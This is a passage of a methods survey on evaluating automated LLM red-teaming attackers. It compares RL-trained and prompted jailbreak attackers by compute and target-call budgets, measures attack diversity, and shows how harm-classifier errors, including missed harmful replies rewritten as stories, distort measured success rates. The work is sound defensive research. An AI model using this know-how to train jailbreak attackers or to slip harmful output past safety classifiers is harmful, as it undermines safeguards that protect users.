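Fair-ASR's rule for warm-up calls comes closest to a rule for training calls. One of its prompted methods builds a collection of strategies before the main attack, and He and colleagues count the target calls this uses. If RL training calls were counted the same way, the result would depend on the size of the benchmark, because the budget is set per request and training serves all the requests together. Yin and colleagues used 15,000 calls for training. On a benchmark with 100 requests, that is 150 calls per request,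 which would disqualify the attacker because the entire Fair-ASR budget is 100. On Yin and colleagues' own 1,700 test cases, it is only about 9 calls each.

Some training hardly uses the target. *Red-Bandit* (2025) compared rewards based on the attacker's prompt, the target's reply, or both. Rewarding the prompt alone gave the highest success rate on one 8-billion-parameter target (82.0%) and the most varied attacks, and it took much less computation. Because this reward needs no reply from the target, a study that counted only target calls could count this training as zero, while a budget measured in FLOPs would include it.

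A tester can also develop attacks on a stand-in model. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on a model with half a billion parameters and sent the resulting attacks to an 8-billion-parameter model that they treated as closed. This took little compute, but the attacks succeeded on only 15% of requests within ten steps. RL-Hammer, an earlier RL method that Yin and colleagues used as a baseline, trains against the defended target and an easier, undefended model together. They count 30,000 training calls for it, twice as many as for their own method. But about half of those calls went to the undefended model, so the two methods are about equal for a tester whose only limit is on calls to the defended target.

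A study should report which model received each training call, because calls to an open model on the tester's own computer and calls to a monitored commercial system have very different costs.

### Pricing training in zero-shot attempts

FLOPs allow a rough exchange rate between training and additional attempts. Suppose the attacker and the judge each have 8 billion parameters and the target has 70 billion. In one attempt, the attacker processes 600 tokens, the target 400 and the judge 500. At 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, the costs are:

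- attacker: 2 × 8 billion × 600 = 0.96 × 10¹³
- target: 2 × 70 billion × 400 = 5.60 × 10¹³
- judge: 2 × 8 billion × 500 = 0.80 × 10¹³

One attempt therefore takes about 7.4 × 10¹³ FLOPs. A training rollout is one attack that the attacker writes during RL, together with the target's reply and the judge's score. It includes everything in an ordinary attempt, plus another forward pass (for example, through the frozen copy used for the KL penalty) and a backward pass to update the weights. A backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, so these two passes add three times the attacker's 0.96 × 10¹³ FLOPs. The rollout takes 10.2 × 10¹³ FLOPs, about 1.4 times as much as an attempt.

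With the computation needed for 100,000 training rollouts, the tester could make about 139,000 zero-shot attempts. If the study matched target calls instead, the zero-shot attacker would get 100,000 attempts. The choice of unit matters less here than whether the budget includes training at all, because the large target accounts for most of the computation under either method.

A larger attacker changes the exchange rate. If a, t and j are the costs of running the attacker, target and judge once, a rollout costs

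1 + 3a / (a + t + j)

times as much as an attempt. With a 70-billion-parameter attacker and everything else the same, the ratio is 2.7, and 100,000 rollouts would pay for 270,000 attempts. The ratio can't exceed 4 under these assumptions, but some training methods update the weights several times on each batch of rollouts, and every additional update takes another forward and backward pass.

Suppose the test has 200 goals and the fine-tuned attacker makes ten attempts at each. If the study matches total computation using the smaller attacker, the zero-shot attacker gets about 705 attempts per goal, which is the same ten plus that goal's share of the 139,000. With 705 attempts, a goal with a 1% chance of success per attempt is almost certain to be achieved at least once. Goals that the zero-shot attacker can never achieve would be unaffected. Comparing the attackers at ten attempts each could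 easily produce a different winner from comparing them at 10 against 705, so a paper needs to state which comparison it made.

Matching total computation can also unfairly disadvantage the fine-tuned attacker. The zero-shot attacker uses its whole budget on the goals in the test, while the fine-tuned attacker may have trained on different goals and could then attack thousands more. Spread over 20,000 goals, the computation used for training would equal only about seven additional attempts per goal.

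### When training pays for itself

The 2022 DeepMind study provides realistic success rates for a break-even calculation, with 3.7% for the zero-shot attacker and 42.3% for the most successful RL attacker. At those rates, the zero-shot attacker needs about 27.0 target calls per success and the RL attacker about 2.4, so once trained, the RL attacker uses about 24.7 fewer calls per success.

Suppose the tester counts the 500,000-call pool of zero-shot questions as a training cost and throws away the successes in it. Training pays for itself when the savings add up to 500,000 calls:

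500,000 / 24.7 ≈ 20,000 successes

The calls made during RL training itself would raise the break-even point, but the study doesn't give their number. If there were also 500,000 of them, the break-even point would be about 40,000 successes.

If the tester keeps the pool's 18,444 successes instead, the decision is only about what to do next. The tester can continue with zero-shot attempts or use R further calls for RL training. After x further calls, the zero-shot attacker has 0.037x new successes and the RL attacker has 0.423(x − R). These are equal when

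x = 0.423R / (0.423 − 0.037) ≈ 1.1R

If training takes 100,000 calls, the RL attacker catches up after about 110,000 calls in total, or about 10,000 after training ends. The two calculations use the same attackers and success rates, but differ in whether they count the pool as overhead or as useful work.

Other choices move the break-even point too:

- Comparing RL with the few-shot attacker, which succeeded 7.7% of the time and learned from the same pool, gives 1.2R.
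- The study trained RL attackers with three penalty settings. If each took R calls and the tester pays for all of them, the comparison with the zero-shot attacker gives 3.3R.
- A tester who also keeps the successes found during training may not have to wait at all. RL started from a supervised attacker that already succeeded 8.7% of the time, so it would be ahead of the zero-shot attacker throughout if its success rate never fell below 3.7%.

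These calculations count every success equally. The word "invisible" appeared in most of this RL attacker's questions, so a tester who counts distinct failures might find that training takes far longer to justify its share of the budget, or never does.

Yin and colleagues give enough detail for a similar calculation with a newer attacker. Their training used 100 cases, went through them ten times and made 15 attempts at each case every time, for 15,000 target calls. In the test, the RL attacker made ten attempts per case. The prompted methods averaged 48.3 calls per case for TAP, 43.8 for PAIR and 114.2 for a search over attack strategies. Total target calls therefore depend on the number of cases:

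| Attacker | 100 cases | 400 cases | 1,700 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL, including training | 16,000 | 19,000 | 32,000 |
| TAP | 4,830 | 19,320 | 82,110 |
| PAIR | 4,380 | 17,520 | 74,460 |
| Strategy search | 11,420 | 45,680 | 194,140 |

Only the last column appears in the paper. The RL attacker's total budget matches the strategy search's after about 144 cases, TAP's after about 390 and PAIR's after about 440. On a benchmark of 100 cases, its budget would be the largest of the four.

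The count is somewhat unfair to the RL attacker because it includes ten calls for every case, even if the first attempt works. If the attacker stopped after one call every time, it would catch up with TAP after about 320 cases. It also succeeded much more often than the prompted methods against this defended target, so its advantage is larger per success than per case.

An easier target could move the break-even point the other way. Against a small undefended model, the strategy search succeeded on 99% of cases and the RL attacker on 100%. Training can hardly raise a success rate that high, though it can still save calls. It would probably save fewer of them on such a target, because a prompted search that stops at its first success will probably need far fewer calls there.

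### Plotting success against the whole budget

Plotting success against budget avoids choosing one budget in advance. The fine-tuned attacker's curve can stay at zero until training ends, while the prompted attacker's curve begins to rise with its first attempt.

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compared four families of attack and found that success follows a saturating exponential as the attacker's computation grows. A curve of this kind has the general form

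S(C) = a(1 − exp(−C/c))

where C is the computation used, a is the highest success rate the attack will reach, and c sets how quickly it gets there. The study also found prompt-based attacks more efficient than optimization-based ones, which agrees with the gap between PAIR and GCG in *Risk Under Pressure*. For a fine-tuned attacker with training cost T, C becomes C − T once training is over. Training can raise the ceiling or make the curve steeper, but it always moves the start to the right.

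In the earlier example with 100 goals, the fine-tuned attacker succeeded on half its attempts at 60 goals and never achieved the rest, while the prompted attacker succeeded on 5% of its attempts at every goal. If training calls are not counted, the fine-tuned attacker leads until about the eighteenth attempt per goal. If training took 15,000 target calls, or 150 per goal, the prompted attacker would have achieved practically every goal by the time training ended, so the fine-tuned attacker would never lead. But with 10,000 goals of the same kinds, training would add only 1.5 calls per goal, and the fine-tuned attacker would lead from the third call to about the seventeenth.

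As with ASR@K, these curves shouldn't extend beyond the budgets tested in the study. The Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* explains that after many samples, the curve depends on the requests that the target almost always handles safely, and a short test will produce few or no successes on those.

### Marginal, total and shared cost

The marginal cost is the budget needed for one more attack, or one more success, once the attacker exists. It is the right number for a tester who already has a fine-tuned attacker, perhaps because somebody else published the weights. It also suits a study of how dangerous such an attacker would be if used by someone who didn't have to train it. It can't show that training was worthwhile.

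Testers deciding whether to train an attacker for one target, and researchers claiming that RL makes better use of a budget than prompting does, should use the total budget, including training, failed runs and the calls that supplied examples. The prompted attacker's total should include its own preparation, such as the 19,200 target calls that Freenor and colleagues used to find better and worse attacks for their prompt optimizer.

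An organization that will use the same attacker on many targets can divide the cost of training among them. With M targets, n cases per target and k calls per case, the cost per target is

T/M + nk

With the figures from Yin and colleagues and 100 cases per target, the RL attacker needs 15,000/M + 1,000 calls per target, where M is the number of targets that share one training run, and TAP needs 4,830. The RL attacker therefore needs fewer calls per target when there are at least four targets, provided it works on all of them without more training and TAP needs about as many calls on each. If it has to be retrained for each target, M is 1 and it needs more than three times as many calls as TAP. Poor transfer, which *Agent Against Agent* describes as common among RL attackers, therefore increases the number of calls as well as lowering the success rate.

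GPT-Red is an extreme case because it was trained at production scale, in what Wallace and colleagues call the largest published RL run for safety. They also added ordinary training tasks to preserve its general skills, and those tasks should count toward its training budget too. No single test could justify a budget that large, but using the attacker to test and train many later models might.

Each target's share of the training budget depends heavily on M, the number of targets, which is easy to exaggerate. Dividing by a hundred future targets can make almost any training run look small. A paper should divide by the number of targets on which it has shown that the attacker works, and report the undivided total next to the result so that readers can divide by their own number of targets.

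## How should the diversity of the prompts found be measured?

Counting successes per call, as the break-even calculations did, gives the fiftieth variant of an attack as much credit as the first example of a new one. Most testers care more about how many failure modes an attacker finds, where a failure mode is a group of successful attacks that exploit the same weakness in the target. Nobody has a complete list of a model's weaknesses, so papers usually measure how much the prompts differ instead. Beutel and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a metric for this, and the common ones can rank the same attackers differently.

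### Differences in wording

Self-BLEU builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each prompt x against all the other prompts in the set V and takes the average:

Self-BLEU(V) = (1/|V|) Σ BLEU(x, V without x)

Hong et al. and Zhao et al. report 1 − Self-BLEU, so a higher figure in their papers means more diversity. They average over n-grams of two to five words, whereas Lee et al. stop at two, so Self-BLEU figures from different papers aren't comparable.

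The entropy of the n-grams looks at the whole set at once:

H = −Σ p(g) log p(g)

Here p(g) is the n-gram g's share of all n-grams in the set. Entropy is low when a few phrases make up most of the text. Distinct-n, a simpler related measure, divides the number of different n-grams by the total number of n-grams.

All of these measures miss paraphrases. Two messages could ask the shop's chatbot for the discount code in completely different words and count as diverse, although they make the same request. Conversely, a request for the discount code and a request for another customer's address might count as similar because they differ by only three words, yet they expose two separate weaknesses. Random words can also inflate measured diversity because they have very high entropy. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could easily raise its measured diversity by adding arbitrary text to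 its attacks, so they penalized long attacks.

### Differences in meaning

A sentence encoder turns each prompt into a vector, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The mean embedding distance is the average of

1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))

over all pairs of prompts, where φ(x) is the embedding of x. This recognizes many paraphrases, but the average stops responding once an attacker has more than a few kinds of attack. Suppose an attacker divides its prompts evenly among m unrelated messages, with a distance d between any two of them. Two prompts drawn at random differ with probability 1 − 1/m, so the mean distance is d(1 − 1/m). That gives 0.5d for two messages, 0.95d for 20 and 0.995d for 200. An attacker with 200 kinds of attack therefore scores only 5% higher than one with 20.

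*QD-Rec* (2026), a paper on generating varied recommendations, reports an example of this. The collection of distinct ideas kept growing, but the diversity score based on mean distance changed little after about the first 100 evaluations.

The Vendi score, which Zhao and colleagues also use, responds better to large numbers. It is an effective number of different prompts, equal to exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between all n prompts, divided by n. If the prompts consist of m unrelated messages in equal shares, the score is exactly m.

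Embedding-based measures depend on the encoder, and encoders respond to more than meaning. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* found that longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training. The mean distance was 0.24 to 0.26 among the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 among the longest third. The attacks grew longer during training, to about twice their original length in two of the three runs. By the final checks, the attackers kept 61% to 63% of their original spread, or 68% to 72% when comparing only attacks of similar length. Length therefore explains some of the apparent loss. It may explain more than this correction removes, because the band for the longest attacks had no upper limit, so attacks within it could still differ substantially in length.

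Encoders also mix an attack's goal with its style, so an attacker that uses one trick on fifty topics can look diverse. Beutel and colleagues find the directions in the embedding space that describe the goals, remove them, and measure distances in what remains. They call the result style diversity.

### Counting groups of attacks

Counting clusters comes closer to counting failure modes. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) use greedy clustering, which takes the successful prompts one at a time and starts a new cluster whenever a prompt isn't similar enough to an existing one. Their cut-off is a cosine similarity of 0.7. When they raised it, the counts for some attackers rose steeply while most of the others levelled off, so the measured gap between two attackers depends on the cut-off. A paper should report the counts at several cut-offs.

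Named categories are easier to interpret. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* assigned each successful training attack to one of seven families. At the end of one run, the largest family accounted for 79% of the successes, compared with 32% in another run. The two attackers had kept almost the same share of their original embedding spread, 64% and 62%, so the mean distance did not reflect this difference. The two measures cover somewhat different attacks, because the spread was calculated within each goal and included failures. The family labels also came from the same encoder, not from people.

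Sometimes a word count is enough to show that prompts lack diversity. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker against a fixed target and found the word "steal" in 54.7% of its prompts and "kill" in another 23.1%. A word count would also have shown the repetition in prompts from the 2022 attacker that kept using "invisible".

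### Successes only, and equal numbers of them

Diversity among failed attacks matters little. In Beutel and colleagues' experiment on unsafe replies, an untrained attacker with one example in its prompt had the highest diversity score of the six attackers, 0.24, compared with 0.02 for ordinary RL. But they measured diversity over all attacks, and only 1% of that attacker's succeeded, so its score almost entirely reflects failed attacks. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* has a similar problem. It compares trained attackers with untrained ones that succeeded on about 3% of attempts, so some of the variety lost in training may have been among attacks that didn't work.

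The samples also have to be the same size. Adding prompts to a set raises Self-BLEU, because each prompt has more text to overlap with, and lowers distinct-n, because common phrases recur. Lee and colleagues and Hong and colleagues therefore draw 100 random subsets of 100 successful prompts from each attacker and average the results. This makes the scores comparable but hides how many prompts succeeded, so a paper needs to report that number too. In one of Hong and colleagues' tests, ordinary RL looked very diverse under strict definitions of success, but only a few of its prompts met them.

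Hong and colleagues' 2024 study was also an early attempt to use more than one definition of success. Their judge gives each reply a probability of being toxic, and they varied the threshold for success across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. At each threshold, they reported the share of prompts that succeeded and how diverse those prompts were. They compared a curiosity-driven RL attacker, which earns extra reward for prompts unlike its earlier ones, with zero-shot, few-shot and other RL attackers. When the task was to continue a movie review, the curiosity-driven attacker succeeded about as often as the other RL attackers, and its prompts were clearly more diverse. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it also succeeded more often than the other attackers.

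But the prompted baselines in that study were weak. All the attackers were versions of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, and the zero-shot instruction was a single sentence that the model had never been trained to follow. The results show what curiosity adds to RL, but they are weak evidence about current prompted attackers.

### Matched success rates

Two attackers can have different success rates even when they are judged by the same threshold. Settings such as the KL penalty trade success against variety, so if two attackers differ in both, the difference may come only from their settings.

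Zhao and colleagues handled this by comparing attackers at three levels of success. Their own method, DiveR-CT, stops rewarding an attack for being more harmful once it passes a set level, which leaves the attacker free to pursue variety. They changed that level to get different success rates and then tuned the curiosity-driven attacker to match. The diversity scores cover successful prompts only:

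| Attacker | Success rate | 1 − Self-BLEU | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| Curiosity-driven | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 |
| DiveR-CT | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 |
| Curiosity-driven | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 |
| DiveR-CT | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 |
| Curiosity-driven | 44.4% | 0.829 | 0.355 |
| DiveR-CT | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.402 |
| Zero-shot | 0.1% | 0.533 | 0.018 |

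DiveR-CT is ahead at every level. But comparing DiveR-CT at 86.9% with the curiosity-driven attacker at 69.2% would have put the curiosity-driven attacker ahead on diversity of wording, 0.802 to 0.746.

No other attacker in the table succeeded as rarely as the zero-shot attacker, so there is none with a similar success rate to compare it with. Its diversity scores are also inconsistent. Its successful prompts were nearly as varied in wording as those of the curiosity-driven attacker at 86.8%, but by embedding distance they were more alike than those of ordinary RL. A paper that reported only one of these measures could have called the zero-shot attacker fairly diverse or hardly diverse at all, depending on the measure.

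Lee and colleagues' 2023 study contains a better comparison of prompting and fine-tuning, although they included both attackers only as baselines. They used the same 1.3-billion-parameter model as a few-shot attacker and as a supervised one, drew the training data and examples from the same pool of prompts, and repeated this with five pools. The target was BlenderBot with 3 billion parameters:

| Pool of prompts | Few-shot success | Supervised success | Few-shot Self-BLEU | Supervised Self-BLEU |
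|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by Bloom | 7.4% | 12.0% | 49.6 | 58.9 |
| Generated by OPT-66B | 33.4% | 41.9% | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| ConvAI2 | 13.1% | 16.4% | 42.7 | 46.6 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 13.9% | 13.7% | 40.1 | 48.3 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 28.6% | 52.6% | 42.5 | 54.9 |

With every pool, the supervised attacker's successes were more alike than the few-shot attacker's. With four pools it also succeeded more often, so its lower diversity is hard to separate from its higher success rate. With Empathetic Dialogues the success rates were almost equal, and the few-shot attacker's successes were still clearly more varied. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on past successes reduced diversity in wording somewhat, at least for these small models.

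Matching the attackers' success rates isn't always practical. If no prompt gets the frozen attacker above 5%, a tester would have to weaken a fine-tuned attacker that reaches 80% until it also succeeds 5% of the time, and nobody would use it that way. It then makes more sense to compare how many different failures each attacker finds within the same budget.

### Expected number of distinct failures

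Suppose each call has a fixed probability q of revealing a particular failure mode. As with repeated attempts at one goal, n independent calls find it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. Adding these probabilities over all the modes gives the expected number of distinct modes found:

E[modes after n calls] = Σ [1 − (1 − q)^n]

where each mode has its own q.

Suppose attacker A exploits one failure mode and succeeds on 40% of its calls. Attacker B can exploit 20 modes, each on 0.2% of its calls, for a total success rate of 4%.

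| Calls | A: successes | A: distinct modes | B: successes | B: distinct modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 40 | 1.0 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 1.0 | 40 | 17.3 |

A always has ten times as many successes as B, but B has found more distinct modes from the 26th call onwards. If training A also took 1,000 target calls, B would have found about 17 modes by the time A was ready.

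The example also shows why equal samples of successes aren't enough. 100 successes from each attacker would include one mode for A and about 19.9 for B, but A needs about 250 calls to collect them and B needs about 2,500. Equal samples measure how varied the successes are, but not what a tester gets for a given number of calls, which the table shows.

In a real study the values of q are unknown, but the tester can estimate the curve from one experiment with N attempts by applying the earlier ASR@K estimator to each observed mode and summing the results. The sum omits modes that never appeared, so the curve can't be extended past N. The formula also doesn't suit an attacker that remembers its earlier attempts and avoids repeating them. In that case, the tester has to run several searches and count the modes found in each.

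Lee and colleagues came close to this kind of measurement. They defined the task as finding as many successful prompts as possible within a fixed number of target calls, while keeping Self-BLEU below a limit. Their attacker uses a statistical model to choose promising prompts from a pool and changes a few words in them. With 20,000 calls and the Bloom pool, it had about 8,240 successes (41.2%) and a Self-BLEU of 46.2. The few-shot attacker in the table above had about 1,480 successes and the supervised one about 2,400, even though both had extra information from the target's replies to the entire pool. But even with a limit on Self-BLEU, the number of successes isn't a count of failure modes, because many of the successful prompts could exploit the same weakness in different words.

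### GFlowNet attackers

Recent work has moved towards training methods that aim for variety from the start. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

π(x) = R(x) / Z

In the earlier example, two wordings succeed 60% and 50% of the time. If each wording's reward equals its success rate, the ideal GFlowNet attacker uses the better one 1.2 times as often as the other. The ideal RL attacker, with a KL penalty of β = 0.01, uses it about 22,000 times as often.

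*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) applied this to red teaming. Good settings were hard to find, so the paper added a second stage that goes back to the original model and fine-tunes it on the high-reward prompts collected in the first. Kwon and colleagues trace the instability to Z, which the model has to estimate during training. They compare prompts in pairs instead, and penalize the attacker by

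[log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]²

Z cancels out of the ratio, so it doesn't need to be estimated. They also ignore pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference is probably noise, and give no reward for gibberish.

Each attacker wrote 1,024 prompts for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The results are averages of three trials:

| Attacker | Success rate | Successes | Clusters |
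|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 2.5% | 26 | 21 |
| RL | 91.7% | 939 | 3 |
| RL with curiosity | 36.8% | 376 | 4 |
| Standard GFlowNet | 93.8% | 960 | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 948 | 134 |

The in-context learning attacker succeeded about one thirty-sixth as often as ordinary RL but found seven times as many clusters. Fine-tuned attackers aren't always less diverse, though, because Stable-GFlowNet far exceeded the prompted attacker in both success rate and number of clusters. The small loss of diversity that Padmakumar and colleagues found after training Qwen3-8B with RL therefore can't be generalized to other ways of training.

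The prompted attacker would probably have reached more clusters with more attempts. Its 26 successes fell into 21 clusters, so at least 16 clusters contain a single success, which suggests it was still finding new kinds of attack. At its success rate, it would need at least 5,300 attempts to reach 134 clusters. Whether that is more calls than Stable-GFlowNet used depends on the calls made in training, which the 1,024 attempts don't include.

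Kwon and colleagues also tested a reward that includes the starting model's probability for each prompt, as the standard GFlowNet's does. That version found 14 clusters. Replacing only this term with a simple filter for gibberish raised the count to 67. Staying close to the starting model protects an RL attacker from collapse, but it can reduce the diversity of prompts from an attacker whose training already encourages variety.

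### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity methods maintain variety by storing attacks of different kinds. The best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible attacks into a grid, for example by type of harm and style of attack, and saves the strongest attack found for each cell. Rainbow Teaming fills such a grid using a model with frozen weights, while *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) trains several specialized attackers to fill one. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026), each cell has a readable label, which helps the target's developers sort the failures.

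The usual measure is coverage, the share of a grid's cells that contain an attack. A cell can contain an attack that failed, so *Manifold of Failure* (2026) separately counts the cells whose attacks pass a threshold for harm. Both measures depend on how the grid's categories were chosen. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which searches for errors in models that grade reasoning, cautions that its five-by-five grid can't represent every possible failure. An attacker trained to fill a particular grid will tend to cover more of it than a prompted attacker that has never seen it, so the prompted attacker's instructions should list the categories. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids a fixed grid by grouping prompts according to their text.

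An attacker's measured diversity can depend heavily on the measure and setup, as the results for Rainbow Teaming show. Kwon and colleagues found 33 clusters among its successful prompts, almost twice as many as for the standard GFlowNet. *OpenRT* (2026), a framework that compares many attacks, gave Rainbow Teaming a diversity score below 0.001 because the method wrote nearly the same prompt for different requests. Kwon and colleagues had combined prompts from several runs with different seeds, which may explain part of the disagreement.

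### Does a diversity reward win only on its own metric?

Hong and colleagues reward their attacker for low Self-BLEU and low embedding similarity and then evaluate it on Self-BLEU and embedding distance. Zhao and colleagues use the same sentence encoder for the reward and the evaluation. A high score then shows that training worked, but the attacker may have satisfied the metric without finding more weaknesses.

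One of Zhao and colleagues' own tests shows this happening. DiveR-CT normally rewards a prompt for being unlike its 16 nearest neighbours among the earlier prompts. When they instead rewarded its average distance from all earlier prompts, the mean embedding distance rose from 0.391 to 0.411, but all three other diversity scores fell. In a long history, one more prompt hardly changes the average, so an attacker can keep repeating an unusual prompt and still collect the reward. DiveR-CT's lead is also less consistent on the metrics it doesn't directly optimize. At the middle level of success, the curiosity-driven attacker had a slightly higher share of distinct three-word sequences, 0.673 against DiveR-CT's 0.648.

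Beutel and colleagues found something similar. Their attacker makes a series of attempts at each goal, and its reward depends on how much each attempt differs from the most similar earlier one. Rewarding differences in style instead of overall differences raised style diversity from 0.38 to 0.48 and left overall diversity about the same (0.15 and 0.14). With only three runs of each, even the gain in style is uncertain. They also read the attacks from their curiosity baseline, which looked fairly uniform despite their measured diversity.

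Their most worrying result is that the attacker's success rate at its assigned goal fell from 15% to 3% after they added the reward for differing from earlier attempts. It still drew some kind of unsafe reply from the target in about 80% of attempts or more. The diversity scores rose while the attacker covered fewer of the harms it had been asked to test, so a tester who looked only at those scores would have missed the problem.

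There is some evidence that rewarding one diversity metric can improve another. Hong and colleagues found that rewarding low Self-BLEU alone also increased embedding distance, which was not part of the reward. But in Kwon and colleagues' table, which counts clusters, adding curiosity to RL raised the count only from 3 to 4, well within the variation between trials. Stable-GFlowNet had no explicit reward for differing from earlier prompts, so its 134 clusters are harder to attribute to an attacker optimizing its own metric.

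A more independent test is to train the target on each attacker's successful prompts and then measure how well it resists other attacks. Zhao and colleagues found that targets trained on DiveR-CT's attacks were more robust on other red-teaming benchmarks than targets trained on attacks from ordinary or curiosity-driven RL. Kwon and colleagues trained one copy of their target to refuse each attacker's prompts, then tested it against the other attackers. The copy trained on the standard GFlowNet's prompts still failed on 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's, while the copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts failed on only 0.03% of the standard GFlowNet's. This suggests that Stable-GFlowNet found most of the weaknesses that the standard GFlowNet relied on, and some that the standard GFlowNet missed. A target that simply learned to refuse more often could produce part of the same pattern, so the test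 should also include harmless requests.

Comparisons of prompted and fine-tuned attackers could use this test together with at least one diversity metric that was not used in training and relies on a different encoder. People could also sort equal-sized samples of each attacker's successful prompts by the weakness they exploit, without knowing which attacker wrote each prompt. This would give the most direct estimate of q for each failure mode, but it takes time, and people will sometimes disagree about whether two prompts exploit the same weakness.

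## How much does the result depend on the harm classifier?

Success rates, calls per success and counts of failure modes all depend on a judge that decides which replies are harmful. Every judge misses some harmful replies and flags some harmless ones. Using the same judge for both attackers doesn't necessarily cancel these mistakes, because the judge may make more of them on replies to one attacker's prompts than on replies to the other's.

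### From the true rate to the measured one

Let a be the true success rate, the share of replies that an ideal expert would call harmful. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags. On average,

measured ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Solving for a gives the true rate:

a = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

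*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and applies it to language-model judges. In its main example, the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, so it overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above.

False positives matter most when success is rare. If an attacker truly succeeds 1% of the time and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3%, the measured rate is 3.9%, and about three quarters of the recorded successes are false. Many zero-shot attackers have measured rates this low, so a small FPR can account for most of their recorded successes.

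If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both attackers' replies, the formula gives

measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

The better attacker still scores higher, but its measured lead is smaller than its true lead. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, a true lead of 10 percentage points is measured as 8.5.

### One judge, two attackers

Error rates that differ between attackers do more damage. Suppose the measured rates are 40% for a fine-tuned attacker and 20% for a prompted one, and the judge has a TPR of 90% for both. The true rates then depend on the FPR:

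| Attacker | Measured ASR | FPR | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 20% | 5% | 17.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 40% | 5% | 41.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 40% | 25% | 23.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 40% | 30% | 16.7% |

At an FPR of 25%, most of the fine-tuned attacker's 20-point lead disappears. Above about 29%, the prompted attacker is actually better.

A judge can be equally accurate on two sets of attacks and still distort the comparison between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two targets each fail on 50% of attacks and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. They differ because the judge's true and false positive rates are 90% and 30% for one target, and 76% and 16% for the other. The same arithmetic applies when comparing two attackers on one target.

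There are good reasons to expect such differences. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks containing strings of nonsense characters may draw more confused, made-up replies, which common judges tend to flag. In one earlier study, the judge flagged replies that contained only an end-of-text marker until the researchers filtered them out. Mode collapse adds to the risk because the replies a collapsed attacker draws may all look alike, so a judge that gets one wrong may get most of them wrong.

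A difference in style can change a classifier's error rate even when it isn't meant to fool the classifier. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 replies that people had already labelled, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a list, a news item and a story. New human labels agreed almost perfectly with the old ones, so the rewriting had hardly changed how harmful the replies were. But when the replies were rewritten as stories, HarmBench's classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful replies than before but wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones, up from 12%. All four classifiers were slightly more accurate on the lists than on the original replies.

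These error rates are enough to reverse a comparison. If two attackers both succeed half the time, but one gets replies written as lists and the other gets stories, HarmBench's classifier would measure their success rates at 51% and 39%, while Llama Guard would measure them at 55% and 58%. The exact figures are uncertain because they are based on only 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies (the 24-point rise is 12 replies). Still, attackers do differ in the style of reply they get, especially if one of them relies on fictional scenarios.

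### The same replies under different judges

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared HarmBench's classifier with three small general-purpose models, each prompted to act as a judge. All four scored the same 596 replies, and human labels put the true success rate at about 45%. Gao reports each judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful), recall (another name for TPR) and accuracy, from which the other figures follow:

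| Judge | TPR | FPR | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

The measured rate ranges from 3% to 53% depending on the classifier, even though the replies are the same. Gao didn't tune the prompts for the three general-purpose models, so better wording might have raised their true positive rates. Other papers that use a prompted judge don't always check the effect of wording either.

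Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, tested eight judges that red-teaming papers commonly use on two attacks against two Llama models. One attack was GCG, the gradient-based method, and the other changed the target's internal workings so that it stopped refusing. Every judge scored the second attack far above GCG, but its lead on Llama 3 ranged from 58 to 91 points depending on the judge.

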